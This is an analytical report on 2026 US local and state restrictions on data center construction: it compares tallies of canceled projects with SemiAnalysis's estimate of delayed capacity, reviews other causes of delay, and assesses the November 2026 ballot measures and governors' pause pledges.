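The industry argues that towns should set higher standards for data centers rather than ban them outright. In *I'm a data center CEO. Communities deserve better partners, not blanket bans* (Crosby, 2026), the head of the developer Compass admits that companies earned some of the skepticism. He wants every developer to answer the same questions about who pays for the grid, where the water comes from and whether its promises are binding. But he argues that blanket moratoriums prevent the conversations that build trust, and that hospitals, banks and emergency services all need data centers.

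Garman (2026) wrote in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* that more than 100 moratoriums were under consideration and that they could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. He also blamed foreign misinformation for some of the opposition, citing "widespread reports" that he did not identify.

Crosby's argument is stronger against permanent bans than against moratoriums, because many local governments, such as Coweta County's, use moratoriums as time to write the standards he recommends. A moratorium may even benefit established developers. The one in Statesville, North Carolina, keeps out new competitors while Compass continues to build its exempted project.

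## How much data center capacity the bans delayed

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that by October 2026, local bans had probably delayed about 2.3 GW of data center capacity that developers were otherwise likely to build. That is roughly 6% of the capacity due to open in 2027. Heatmap News found at least $260 billion of canceled investment in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests a much larger effect, but many of the canceled projects were early proposals that might have failed anyway.

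### Projects lost to local opposition

Heatmap surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media to find data center projects canceled after sustained local opposition. It found 25 in 2025, which would have needed at least 4.7 GW of power, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. There were six in 2024. By early August 2026, Heatmap had found more than 50 that year.

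In Michigan, 71% of the proposals that met opposition fell through, as did 56% in Indiana, compared with about half nationally, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). These percentages leave out projects that nobody fought, so they don't show that Michigan turns away most data centers. A local refusal isn't always final. Saline, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported.

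Two other organizations keep similar tallies. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counts delays as well as cancellations, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects that community opposition has stopped, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026).

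| Tally | Period | Projects | Size | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | At least 4.7 GW | Cancellations |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled projects |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed projects |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed projects |
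| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancellations |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Not stated | $130 billion | Cancellations |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Not stated | At least $260 billion | Cancellations |

The count of 75 projects became widely known through headlines such as *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026). Most of the 75 were probably delayed rather than cancelled. Fortune reported a little over 20 cancellations for the same quarter, so if the two lists overlap, more than 50 of the projects may still have been pending.

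Data Center Watch's count fell 40% after the first quarter, to 45 projects, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch's researchers had called the first quarter a "structural shift" rather than a temporary spike.

The count of blocked and delayed projects fell just as towns began passing moratoriums much faster. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) shows 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. A comparison of Heatmap's and The Information's lists implied only about 40 for June 2026, so the surge probably began before July. If moratoriums were the main reason that projects stopped, the count should have risen too, although a moratorium passed in June might not delay a project until months later.

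The $130 billion that Heatmap reported for the third quarter has nothing to do with Data Center Watch's $130 billion for the first. It is also about twice Relae's figure for the same three months. Heatmap may have searched more widely or estimated the cost of projects differently. (Johnson's article gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a slip for $271 billion.)

Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of data center projects disclose their planned investment. If the other 40% were as expensive on average, the total for 2026 would be about $430 billion rather than $260 billion. The $430 billion figure is probably too high, since large projects attract more reporting.

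Few of these cancellations seem to have resulted from bans. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that of the 16 projects Relae counted in the third quarter, local governments denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. A town doesn't need a moratorium to deny a rezoning. Some of the developers who withdrew may have expected a ban, but local governments already had most of the power to stop these projects.

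The La Osa Energy Center in Pinal County, Arizona, for example, would have combined a large data center with gas-fired power. The county had no moratorium, so a tally of moratoriums would not include it. However, it allowed data centers only in industrial areas. Its zoning board recommended rezoning the site as industrial, but in August the elected supervisors rejected the project, with one dissent. According to Heatmap News' *People Who Hate Renewables Hate Data Centers, Too* (2026), the county had not approved any data center since it adopted that rule, which made it a de facto no-go zone.

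Heatmap compared the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend in 2026. Capacity is a better measure than spending, because a developer would have spread the cost of a canceled campus over several years, and a company that loses one site can spend the money at another.

At Project Sail's cost of about $19 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for almost 14 GW, but it would pay for only 4 to 5 GW at Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion, which includes all the chips. Counting projects instead gives a little over 9 GW, based on 50 projects of the average size in 2025. Local opposition therefore probably canceled between 4 and 14 GW of proposals in nine months, several times the capacity SemiAnalysis says the bans delayed.

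### SemiAnalysis's audit of restricted areas

SemiAnalysis assessed which projects in its own forecast a local restriction would delay. In September it estimated that about 1.5 GW, or 7.5%, of the roughly 20 GW inside restricted areas faced delay. In October it raised the estimate to 2.3 GW across three projects, or 11% of about 21 GW. Tom's Hardware reported that the October figure excludes the Texas permit freeze.

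The firm compiles its forecast from local permit filings, utility documents and satellite images of each site. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, write that a project starts to look likely once the developer has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. The firm also checks for orders of equipment with long delivery times, because those orders require deposits.

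The audit found that a moratorium usually fails to delay a nearby project for one of three reasons.

Some bans passed in places that had little data center construction to delay. Four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers and only early-stage proposals when SemiAnalysis checked them in the spring. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, which the governor vetoed in April, but developers had planned less than 5 MW in the whole state.

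A ban might not stop a project if the developer already has the approval that the town has stopped giving, as at the Landover Mall site in Maryland, or has vested rights under the old rules.

A moratorium can expire too soon to delay a project. A data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land to opening. Suppose a developer buys a site in January 2026 and won't need a building permit until late 2027. A one-year moratorium passed in July 2026 would end before the developer needed the permit.

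The last of these is the least reliable, because a local government can renew its moratorium, as Prince George's County did. If many more do so in 2027, the extensions could delay projects that SemiAnalysis considered safe.

The audit covered more than 300 moratoriums, while The Information had counted more than 500 bans. The bans missing from the audit are probably in smaller places, but a small township can have a very large data center site. The three delayed projects average about 770 MW each, nearly the size of Project Sail, so one missed project of that size would raise the delayed total by a third.

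SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the question. It sells its data to the largest technology companies, industrial suppliers and Wall Street investors, many of whom would lose money if construction slowed. Customers pay for the project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check the audit. But those customers need to know about delays, and the firm has reported long ones at projects backed by companies as large as Oracle.

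The organizations that count lost projects also stand to make more money if developers see local opposition as a threat. Heatmap sells information about that opposition through a service called Heatmap Pro, and Data Center Watch charges for its second-quarter report.

### Three different totals for 2027

Press reports give SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2027 as 33.8, 38 and 50 GW. The 33.8 GW figure covers the 20 states where SemiAnalysis expects the most new capacity, according to Barkin and colleagues. The 38 GW figure, reported by Tom's Hardware, appears to cover the whole United States, which would leave about 4 GW for the other 30 states. The 50 GW figure is for the world, where *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 GW.

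The 2.3 GW of delayed capacity is 7% of the total for the 20 states, 6% of the apparent national total and less than 5% of the global total. The national share is the most useful comparison because the bans are American, but it may overstate the effect on 2027, since some of the delayed capacity could have been due later.

The forecast could be too high. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter said SemiAnalysis's earlier figure of 43 GW for 2027 was too aggressive and guessed it would be about 25 GW. If American construction were half the forecast, the same 2.3 GW would be about 12% of the total.

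Gerstner called his estimate a hunch, and the construction evidence is against it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues identified 40 campuses with more than 24 GW due in 2027, most of them more than half finished, and said several hundred other sites were at an advanced stage. Roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 GW in the top 20 states was under construction by November, and a local ban rarely stops a building once work has begun. Developers had not started the remaining 8.5 GW or so.

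### Why both counts can be right

Developers propose far more data centers than they will finish, because announcing one costs little, while building one takes land, power, permits, equipment and usually a tenant. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, large users across the country had requested more than 1,000 GW of grid connections by June 2026, twice the level of six months earlier. In Texas alone, they considered 311 GW of the requests to be "phantom" demand from projects unlikely to be built.

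Data City, a 5 GW campus announced in Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. By June, satellite images showed no work on the site, and the developer's website had little more than a contact button. When APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in the state, with a first phase due in early 2026, it was still looking for a development partner and a customer.

If a county had rejected either project, Heatmap could have counted it as a multibillion-dollar cancellation, but SemiAnalysis would not have counted it at all, because it leaves such projects out of its forecast until they make progress. SemiAnalysis's 2.3 GW figure therefore measures the bans' effect on likely data centers, while the cancellation totals also include many unlikely ones.

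The firm argues that opposition often stops a speculative rezoning but rarely a funded project already under way. This fits CRG's project in Festus and Project Sail in Coweta County, which both continued despite strong opposition.

But a developer may have fully intended to build a canceled project, even one that was years from opening. Compass, an experienced developer, withdrew from a large project in Prince William County, Virginia, that SemiAnalysis counts among the proposals that had no equipment on order or delivery due in 2026. Losing such a project would reduce capacity in 2029 or 2030 rather than 2027, unless the developer found another site.

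Developers often look for another site. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that companies increasingly withdraw before a vote to avoid a public rejection that opponents could cite elsewhere, then move to a friendlier place or submit a new design. A cancellation total includes the lost site but doesn't subtract its replacement.

Heatmap's count of canceled projects and SemiAnalysis's count of delayed ones both omit data centers that companies never proposed because local rules had already led them to look elsewhere.

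The amount of capacity the bans delayed is the hardest effect to estimate. It would be small if developers built in a neighboring county instead, and much larger if bans covered most of the places with spare power. To measure it, researchers would have to compare new proposals in places that passed bans with proposals in similar places that didn't.

A well-funded developer can also face a serious delay without a ban. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned to power Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with two on-site gas plants. Under the plan, each would have emitted just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter federal rules apply, but state regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

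In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit much less but still need gas. The state land office had refused to let the pipeline that would supply them cross state land, the pipeline's developer lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. In June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis moved its forecast to 2029.

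Local opposition slowed every step of this, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but the delay of about two years came from air permits and a pipeline, so an audit of moratoriums would leave it out. The 2.3 GW is therefore a reasonable estimate of what local bans delayed, but it is too low for what opponents delayed by bans and all other means.

### What else delays a data center

Bans are one of several causes of delay, and a typical moratorium is shorter than the wait for some equipment. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reported that power shortages and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were. The table below shows SemiAnalysis's figures for grid connection and equipment waits.

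| Cause of delay | Typical wait | What developers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local moratorium | 6 to 18 months, unless extended | Wait, redesign or move |
| Grid connection | 7 to 10 years in several metro areas | Build on-site power or buy land with a connection |
| Transformers and switchgear | Usually more than a year | Order before construction or buy from Chinese suppliers |
| Transformer bushings, a part that large transformers need | 3 to 5 years | Pay early for a place in the queue |
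| Gas turbines | Several years | Pay deposits or use fuel cells |

These waits can overlap. If a developer has to wait three years for a transformer, a one-year moratorium may not delay the project, as long as the developer can order the transformer and do other work during the moratorium. This is one reason many bans have little effect on opening dates.

A moratorium can also hold up a developer's request for a grid connection, as RCM Hill argued in its suit against Hill County, Texas. If the developer loses its place in a queue that lasts several years, a short moratorium could cause a much longer delay.

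Long waits for grid connections have pushed developers toward on-site power, which has its own delays. A gas plant needs turbines, an air permit and a pipeline, as Oracle found in New Mexico. Some companies instead pay the utility to build what they need, as Meta is doing in Louisiana.

**Transformers and turbines.** GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are booked three to four years ahead on their main equipment lines. Hitachi announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025, but it isn't due to open until 2028. Suppliers give places in the queue to customers that pay part of the price early, commonly 10% to 15% for on-site power equipment. This favors large companies and makes it harder for a small developer to catch up after a local delay.

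Because of the shortage, a canceled project may also free equipment for another. If a developer with a transformer on order loses its site, the manufacturer can sell that place in the queue to the next buyer. The cancellation then does not necessarily reduce the country's total data center capacity by much.

Construction problems can delay even well-funded data centers. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW of a flagship New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took 10 or 11 months, which it still considers very fast. Suppliers delivered some parts late, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer than putting up the building. Builders elsewhere complain of workers who don't show up, and some use prefabricated sections so they need fewer workers.

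Data centers can fall behind schedule without a local ban. At Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia equipment all contributed to missed deadlines. The developer first promised to begin delivery by mid-2025, then moved the date to the end of that year.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips could replace data centers and power as the main constraint on AI computing in 2027 or 2028. If that happens, some finished buildings could wait for equipment, and a ban that delays a building by six months would have less effect on how much AI computing companies can do. The forecast also casts doubt on The Next Web's conclusion in August that chips had stopped being a bottleneck for good.

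These causes are hard to rank by capacity because several can delay the same project. Still, the evidence suggests that problems with power and electrical equipment delayed more capacity than local bans did. These problems affect projects in nearly every state, including those with no organized opposition, while SemiAnalysis found only three likely projects that a local ban would hold up.

### Would half of 2026's capacity slip?

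Data from the research firm Sightline Climate led many people to believe in the spring of 2026 that half of that year's data centers would be late or canceled. In February, the firm had found that construction had begun on 5 GW of the capacity due that year but had not begun on up to 11 GW, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the 11 GW could open in 2026 only if developers worked much faster than usual.

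On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. It reported that only about 5 GW of the about 12 GW of data center capacity due in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Within days, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, other outlets ran headlines based on this about half of the country's planned data centers being delayed or canceled.

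Their first objection is that Sightline's list is too short. They say satellite images showed more than 5 GW under construction by just two of the largest technology companies, not counting buildings that other developers were building for them. Sightline probably tracked large projects that developers had publicly announced, which are more likely to be delayed than those an experienced company builds quietly.

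They also argue that most of the missing capacity was never likely to open in 2026. One public estimate included 1.2 GW that year from a campus near San Marcos, Texas, although the campus's developer, Cloudburst, had promised only 50 MW. Cloudburst was late delivering even that, so the real delay was about 4% of what the estimate implied.

SemiAnalysis has the better argument about the headlines. A project that isn't under construction hasn't necessarily been canceled, and a plan that was unrealistic from the start is weak evidence of how many real projects are in trouble. Sightline's own analyst, Olivia Wang, told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat the record set in 2025, which does not suggest a collapse in construction. But Sightline's warning was still useful to anyone who took developers' announcements at face value.

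There seems to be no reliable total yet for the capacity that opened in 2026. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW for 2025. In June, SemiAnalysis reported that its forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. Its forecast for space that they and others rent had changed by less than 5%. These stable forecasts suggest that the firm had not found widespread new delays while local bans were spreading, though they don't prove that the buildings opened.

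By October, very large campuses were operating in Abilene, Texas, and in Indiana and Georgia. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that companies had also signed almost $1 trillion of binding data center leases since January. Tenants probably wouldn't have committed that much if they had expected local bans to stop most of the buildings, though many of the leases may be for sites that already had permits.

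Davis and Olson also found at the end of October that construction was still surging despite the growing backlash. Most of the capacity due in 2027 was already too far along for a new moratorium to stop, but developers had not yet started building most of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected in 2028.

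## The November 2026 votes and what they put at risk

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and supporters of limits won 40. At least eight states also elected governors who had called for a statewide pause or promised to extend one. The new governors could affect far more capacity than the local votes, mainly because one of them will govern Texas.

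### The local measures

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) sorted the measures by type for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections. The table combines a few of the categories.

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Ban large data centers, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
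| Pause data centers for six months | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Set zoning rules where there were none | 2 | Ohio | Passed |
| Require voter approval of large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers that want tax incentives | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
| Advise officials against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advise officials in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
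| Rezone land, allow data centers on it or uphold terms for a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Failed |
| Require stricter review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

Many of the partial bans set their limit at 25 MW, which keeps out hyperscale campuses but allows smaller buildings. The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury passed 25 MW limits (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

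In Janesville, Wisconsin, the developer Viridian Partners had proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW campus on the site of a closed General Motors plant, according to Ballotpedia News. Voters decided that any project there costing more than $450 million needs their approval. The measure prevents the city council from approving the campus alone, but does not reject it.

Most of the margins were wide. The limits won more than 70% of the vote in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton, Ohio, according to a founder of the campaign group Conserve Ohio who was interviewed for *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The group had backed charter amendments in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed.

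Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data center development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Nine of the measures were only advisory and several others set conditions, so the article overstates the results when it says that every place except Harwood, North Dakota, either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

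These results were unofficial, and no national tally appears to use certified ones. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) warned that late ballots could shift the counts slightly. Ballotpedia's totals had not changed by November 13. It counted 46 wins for limits in 47 votes during the year, including six before November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Certification is unlikely to reverse many outcomes because the margins were so wide.

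The figure of 41 may be too low. The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 45 measures, and the Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* reports twice as many Maine towns as Ballotpedia's list, although some of them may have voted on another day. A national list could easily miss a few measures because Maine's secretary of state does not report results for local questions. Redbud Consulting had to get them from each town for *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

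### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo, was the only place where the side favoring restrictions lost. Its mayor, Blake Hankey, signed a nondisclosure agreement in July 2025 with Applied Digital, a Texas company that wanted to build a data center for Oracle. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. The city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for the project the same month.

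Michael Swartz, a software developer worried about noise near an elementary school, formed a group with other residents and drafted an amendment to the city's charter. The amendment would have required the city to get an independent review of the technical information, hold a public hearing and support its decision with written findings before approving a large industrial project. It would not have affected Applied Digital's two already approved buildings, which total 280 MW.

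Hankey argued that the requirements would be too expensive for a small city and could affect other businesses. The regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers against the amendment. Swartz also complained that a rewritten summary on the ballot made the proposal sound burdensome, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Voters rejected the amendment, 325 to 105.

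Harwood's ballot did not ask whether people wanted a data center, although several headlines reported the result as a vote in favor of data centers, including that of Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Hankey and Swartz both rejected that reading. The result may be better evidence of the effect of campaigning, since Harwood's mayor and business groups fought the measure, whereas nobody formally opposed Monterey Park's ban in June.

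### What the local results can show

Most measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. In September, 31 of the 38 measures then listed for 2026 had qualified through citizen petitions (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). A town where few people minded a data center would rarely vote on one, so 40 wins out of 41 do not show how the average town would vote.

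The margins are less surprising. About four in five people who took a side in the Annenberg survey that ended in July opposed a local data center, slightly more than the 77% in November. The petitions may have affected which places held votes more than they affected the results.

There were also no measures in Texas, Virginia or Georgia, the largest markets. Ohio had 21 of the 41. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution could do much more than these local measures, because it would ban data centers above 25 MW statewide. Its backers failed to collect the required 413,487 signatures by July and are now aiming for November 2027. They may find plenty of support, since 71% of Ohioans in an October poll by Bowling Green State University favored a temporary ban on new construction.

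More local votes are scheduled for December. Clarksville, Arkansas, holds two referendums on December 1 on up to $55 billion of bonds for a data center. They cover only the financing, not the building itself. Hollis, Maine, votes on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium. Officials lowered its size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, so it would cover even a small data center. Mandan, North Dakota, decides on December 15 whether to ban data centers of 25 MW or more, in response to a project that has not begun construction.

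### The new governors

The newly elected governors of Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas campaigned on stopping or pausing data center construction, according to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026). The winners in New York and Oregon promised to extend existing pauses. Candidates who wanted a moratorium were also leading in Alaska and Kansas on November 6. Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, also called for a pause, though developers had planned very little construction there.

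Both parties had candidates who wanted a pause. Barkin and colleagues looked at the 20 nominees for governor in ten states with a large share of planned data center capacity. Nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted only conditions, with each party split about evenly between the two positions. In Ohio and Oregon, both nominees wanted a pause.

The influence of data centers on these elections is harder to measure. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question asked about AI and data centers together, and a voter can consider several issues major. Ruddock points out that people were also worried about grocery prices and corruption.

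The industry's campaign spending seems to have achieved little. Groups linked to Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on races across the country. One affiliate spent heavily in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

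Georgia voters also gave Democrats a third seat on the state's five-member Public Service Commission, and with it control for the first time since 1996. The commission sets Georgia Power's rates, so it can decide how much data centers pay toward new power plants and lines. Those decisions could last much longer than a pause on construction.

### Texas after the election

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, said during the campaign that she would impose a moratorium on data centers until the state passed a law. She wanted the law to give communities a say, protect households from higher electricity bills and end the industry's tax incentives.

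When Barkin and colleagues assessed this plan two days before the election, Abbott's permit freeze was in force. They calculated that the freeze would last about eight months if Hinojosa kept it through the legislative session, and close to a year if she waited for new rules to take effect. The state's environmental agency resumed its reviews in mid-November, so she would have to start a new freeze.

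| Date | What happens in Texas |
| --- | --- |
| December 10, 2026 | ERCOT, the grid operator, is due to report on its data center audit |
| January 12, 2027 | The legislature meets |
| January 19, 2027 | Hinojosa takes office, on the usual schedule |
| May 31, 2027 | The regular session ends |
| Late August 2027 | Most new laws can take effect, unless they pass with two-thirds support |

A freeze starting January 19 would last a little over four months if it ended with the session, and a little over seven if it continued until late August. Developers have about nine weeks between mid-November and the change of governor to get permits under Abbott. That may be enough for a routine stormwater permit, but a large gas plant's air permit usually takes much longer.

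Hinojosa may also have less control over the permits than Abbott did. The governor appoints the three commissioners who run the environmental agency, but their six-year terms are staggered, so she would start with Abbott's appointees. They might not support a freeze from her, even though they went along with his.

Democrats won the Texas House, but Republicans kept the Senate, so Hinojosa will probably need Republican votes to end the sales tax exemption for data centers, which Good Jobs First estimates will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. If she holds out for a law that the Senate won't pass, a freeze could outlast the session. A compromise on who pays for the grid looks easier, since Abbott also wanted data centers to pay.

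### How much 2028 capacity is exposed

SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW of data center capacity in 2028. Developers had not started building most of it by November. Barkin and colleagues examined 13 states that account for 43.5 GW of the total. Ten of those states were electing governors. They left out Virginia and Mississippi, which had no state elections that month.

If every state with a pro-pause candidate had elected one, those states would have contained about 30 GW of the 2028 capacity. If the less restrictive candidate had won in each state, the states electing a pro-pause candidate would have contained 5.7 GW, mainly in Ohio and Oregon, where both candidates wanted a pause.

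The capacity actually at risk is much closer to 30 GW. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the national additions, or about 18 GW, and another 5.7 GW was exposed regardless of who won, for a total of about 24 GW. Pause candidates also won in Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico, which probably brings the total nearer to 30 GW, though SemiAnalysis did not publish a figure for every state in text. A total of 24 to 30 GW is 39% to 48% of the capacity due in 2028.

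Stock and Thornton's 40% figure is similar, although it comes from the market research company Cleanview, which has its own list of pending projects.

Most of this capacity may still open. It counts as exposed only because it is planned for a state whose governor has promised a pause. A pause would delay a project that still needs one of the suspended approvals before the pause ends.

Suppose a data center in Texas takes 18 months to build and is due to open in December 2028, so its developer needs permits by June 2027. If a freeze ended on May 31 and the agency had kept reviewing applications during it, the data center could open on time. If the freeze lasted until late August, the opening would slip by less than three months, to about the end of February 2029, but the whole data center would drop out of the 2028 total.

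SemiAnalysis's audit of local bans gives a rough idea of how much capacity could be delayed. The firm estimated that 7.5% of the capacity inside restricted areas faced delay in September and 11% in October. The same shares of 24 to 30 GW would be about 1.8 to 3.3 GW. A long state freeze would probably delay a larger share, because nearly every large project needs state permits and many of the 2028 projects are at an early stage.

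Some governors may settle for conditions instead. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade, redesign its cooling system or negotiate with the community, and then build. Meeting the conditions takes time and money, but the developer knows what it has to do.

Developers could also move projects to other states. In September, Pennsylvania had 32.2 GW of proposed capacity, Virginia had 24.9 GW and Texas had 30.2 GW, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026). Neither Pennsylvania nor Virginia is on Stock and Thornton's list of states whose governor promised a pause. But new grid connections commonly take four to seven years where capacity is limited, so a developer that left Texas in 2027 would probably still miss a 2028 opening unless it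 already had a site with power.

### The market fall of November 5

On Thursday, November 5, the S&P 500 fell more than 4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, and investors lost $2.3 trillion. Stock and Thornton attribute the fall to expectations of tighter regulation after the election. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), also cites worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending.

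Data center limits alone don't seem to explain such large losses. At Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping all 30 GW of exposed capacity would cost $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Investors lost more than that in a day, even though a pause would delay most of the capacity rather than cancel it. They may have expected the limits to spread or last for years, but the election seems more likely to have added to doubts they already had.

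The timing is also weak evidence against the election explanation. Voters had decided most of the important races by Tuesday night, and the sharp fall came on Thursday, but investors can take a day or two to work out what a result means.

### What Congress may do

Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda and lead to hearings and subpoenas. Some of the new senators campaigned on data centers. Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan supported a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township and said he wanted federal regulation of the industry. James Talarico of Texas called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, but that decision belongs to the Texas legislature.

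A federal limit on construction is unlikely soon. It would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and his administration wants data centers built faster.

On December 1 the outgoing House voted 249 to 176 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, and by the next day the bill had gone to Trump. Gibbs reports that it would shorten federal approvals for large energy projects, including high-voltage transmission lines. This could eventually help data centers that are waiting for a grid connection, but developers would still need state and local approvals, such as an air permit from Texas or a rezoning from a town in Ohio.
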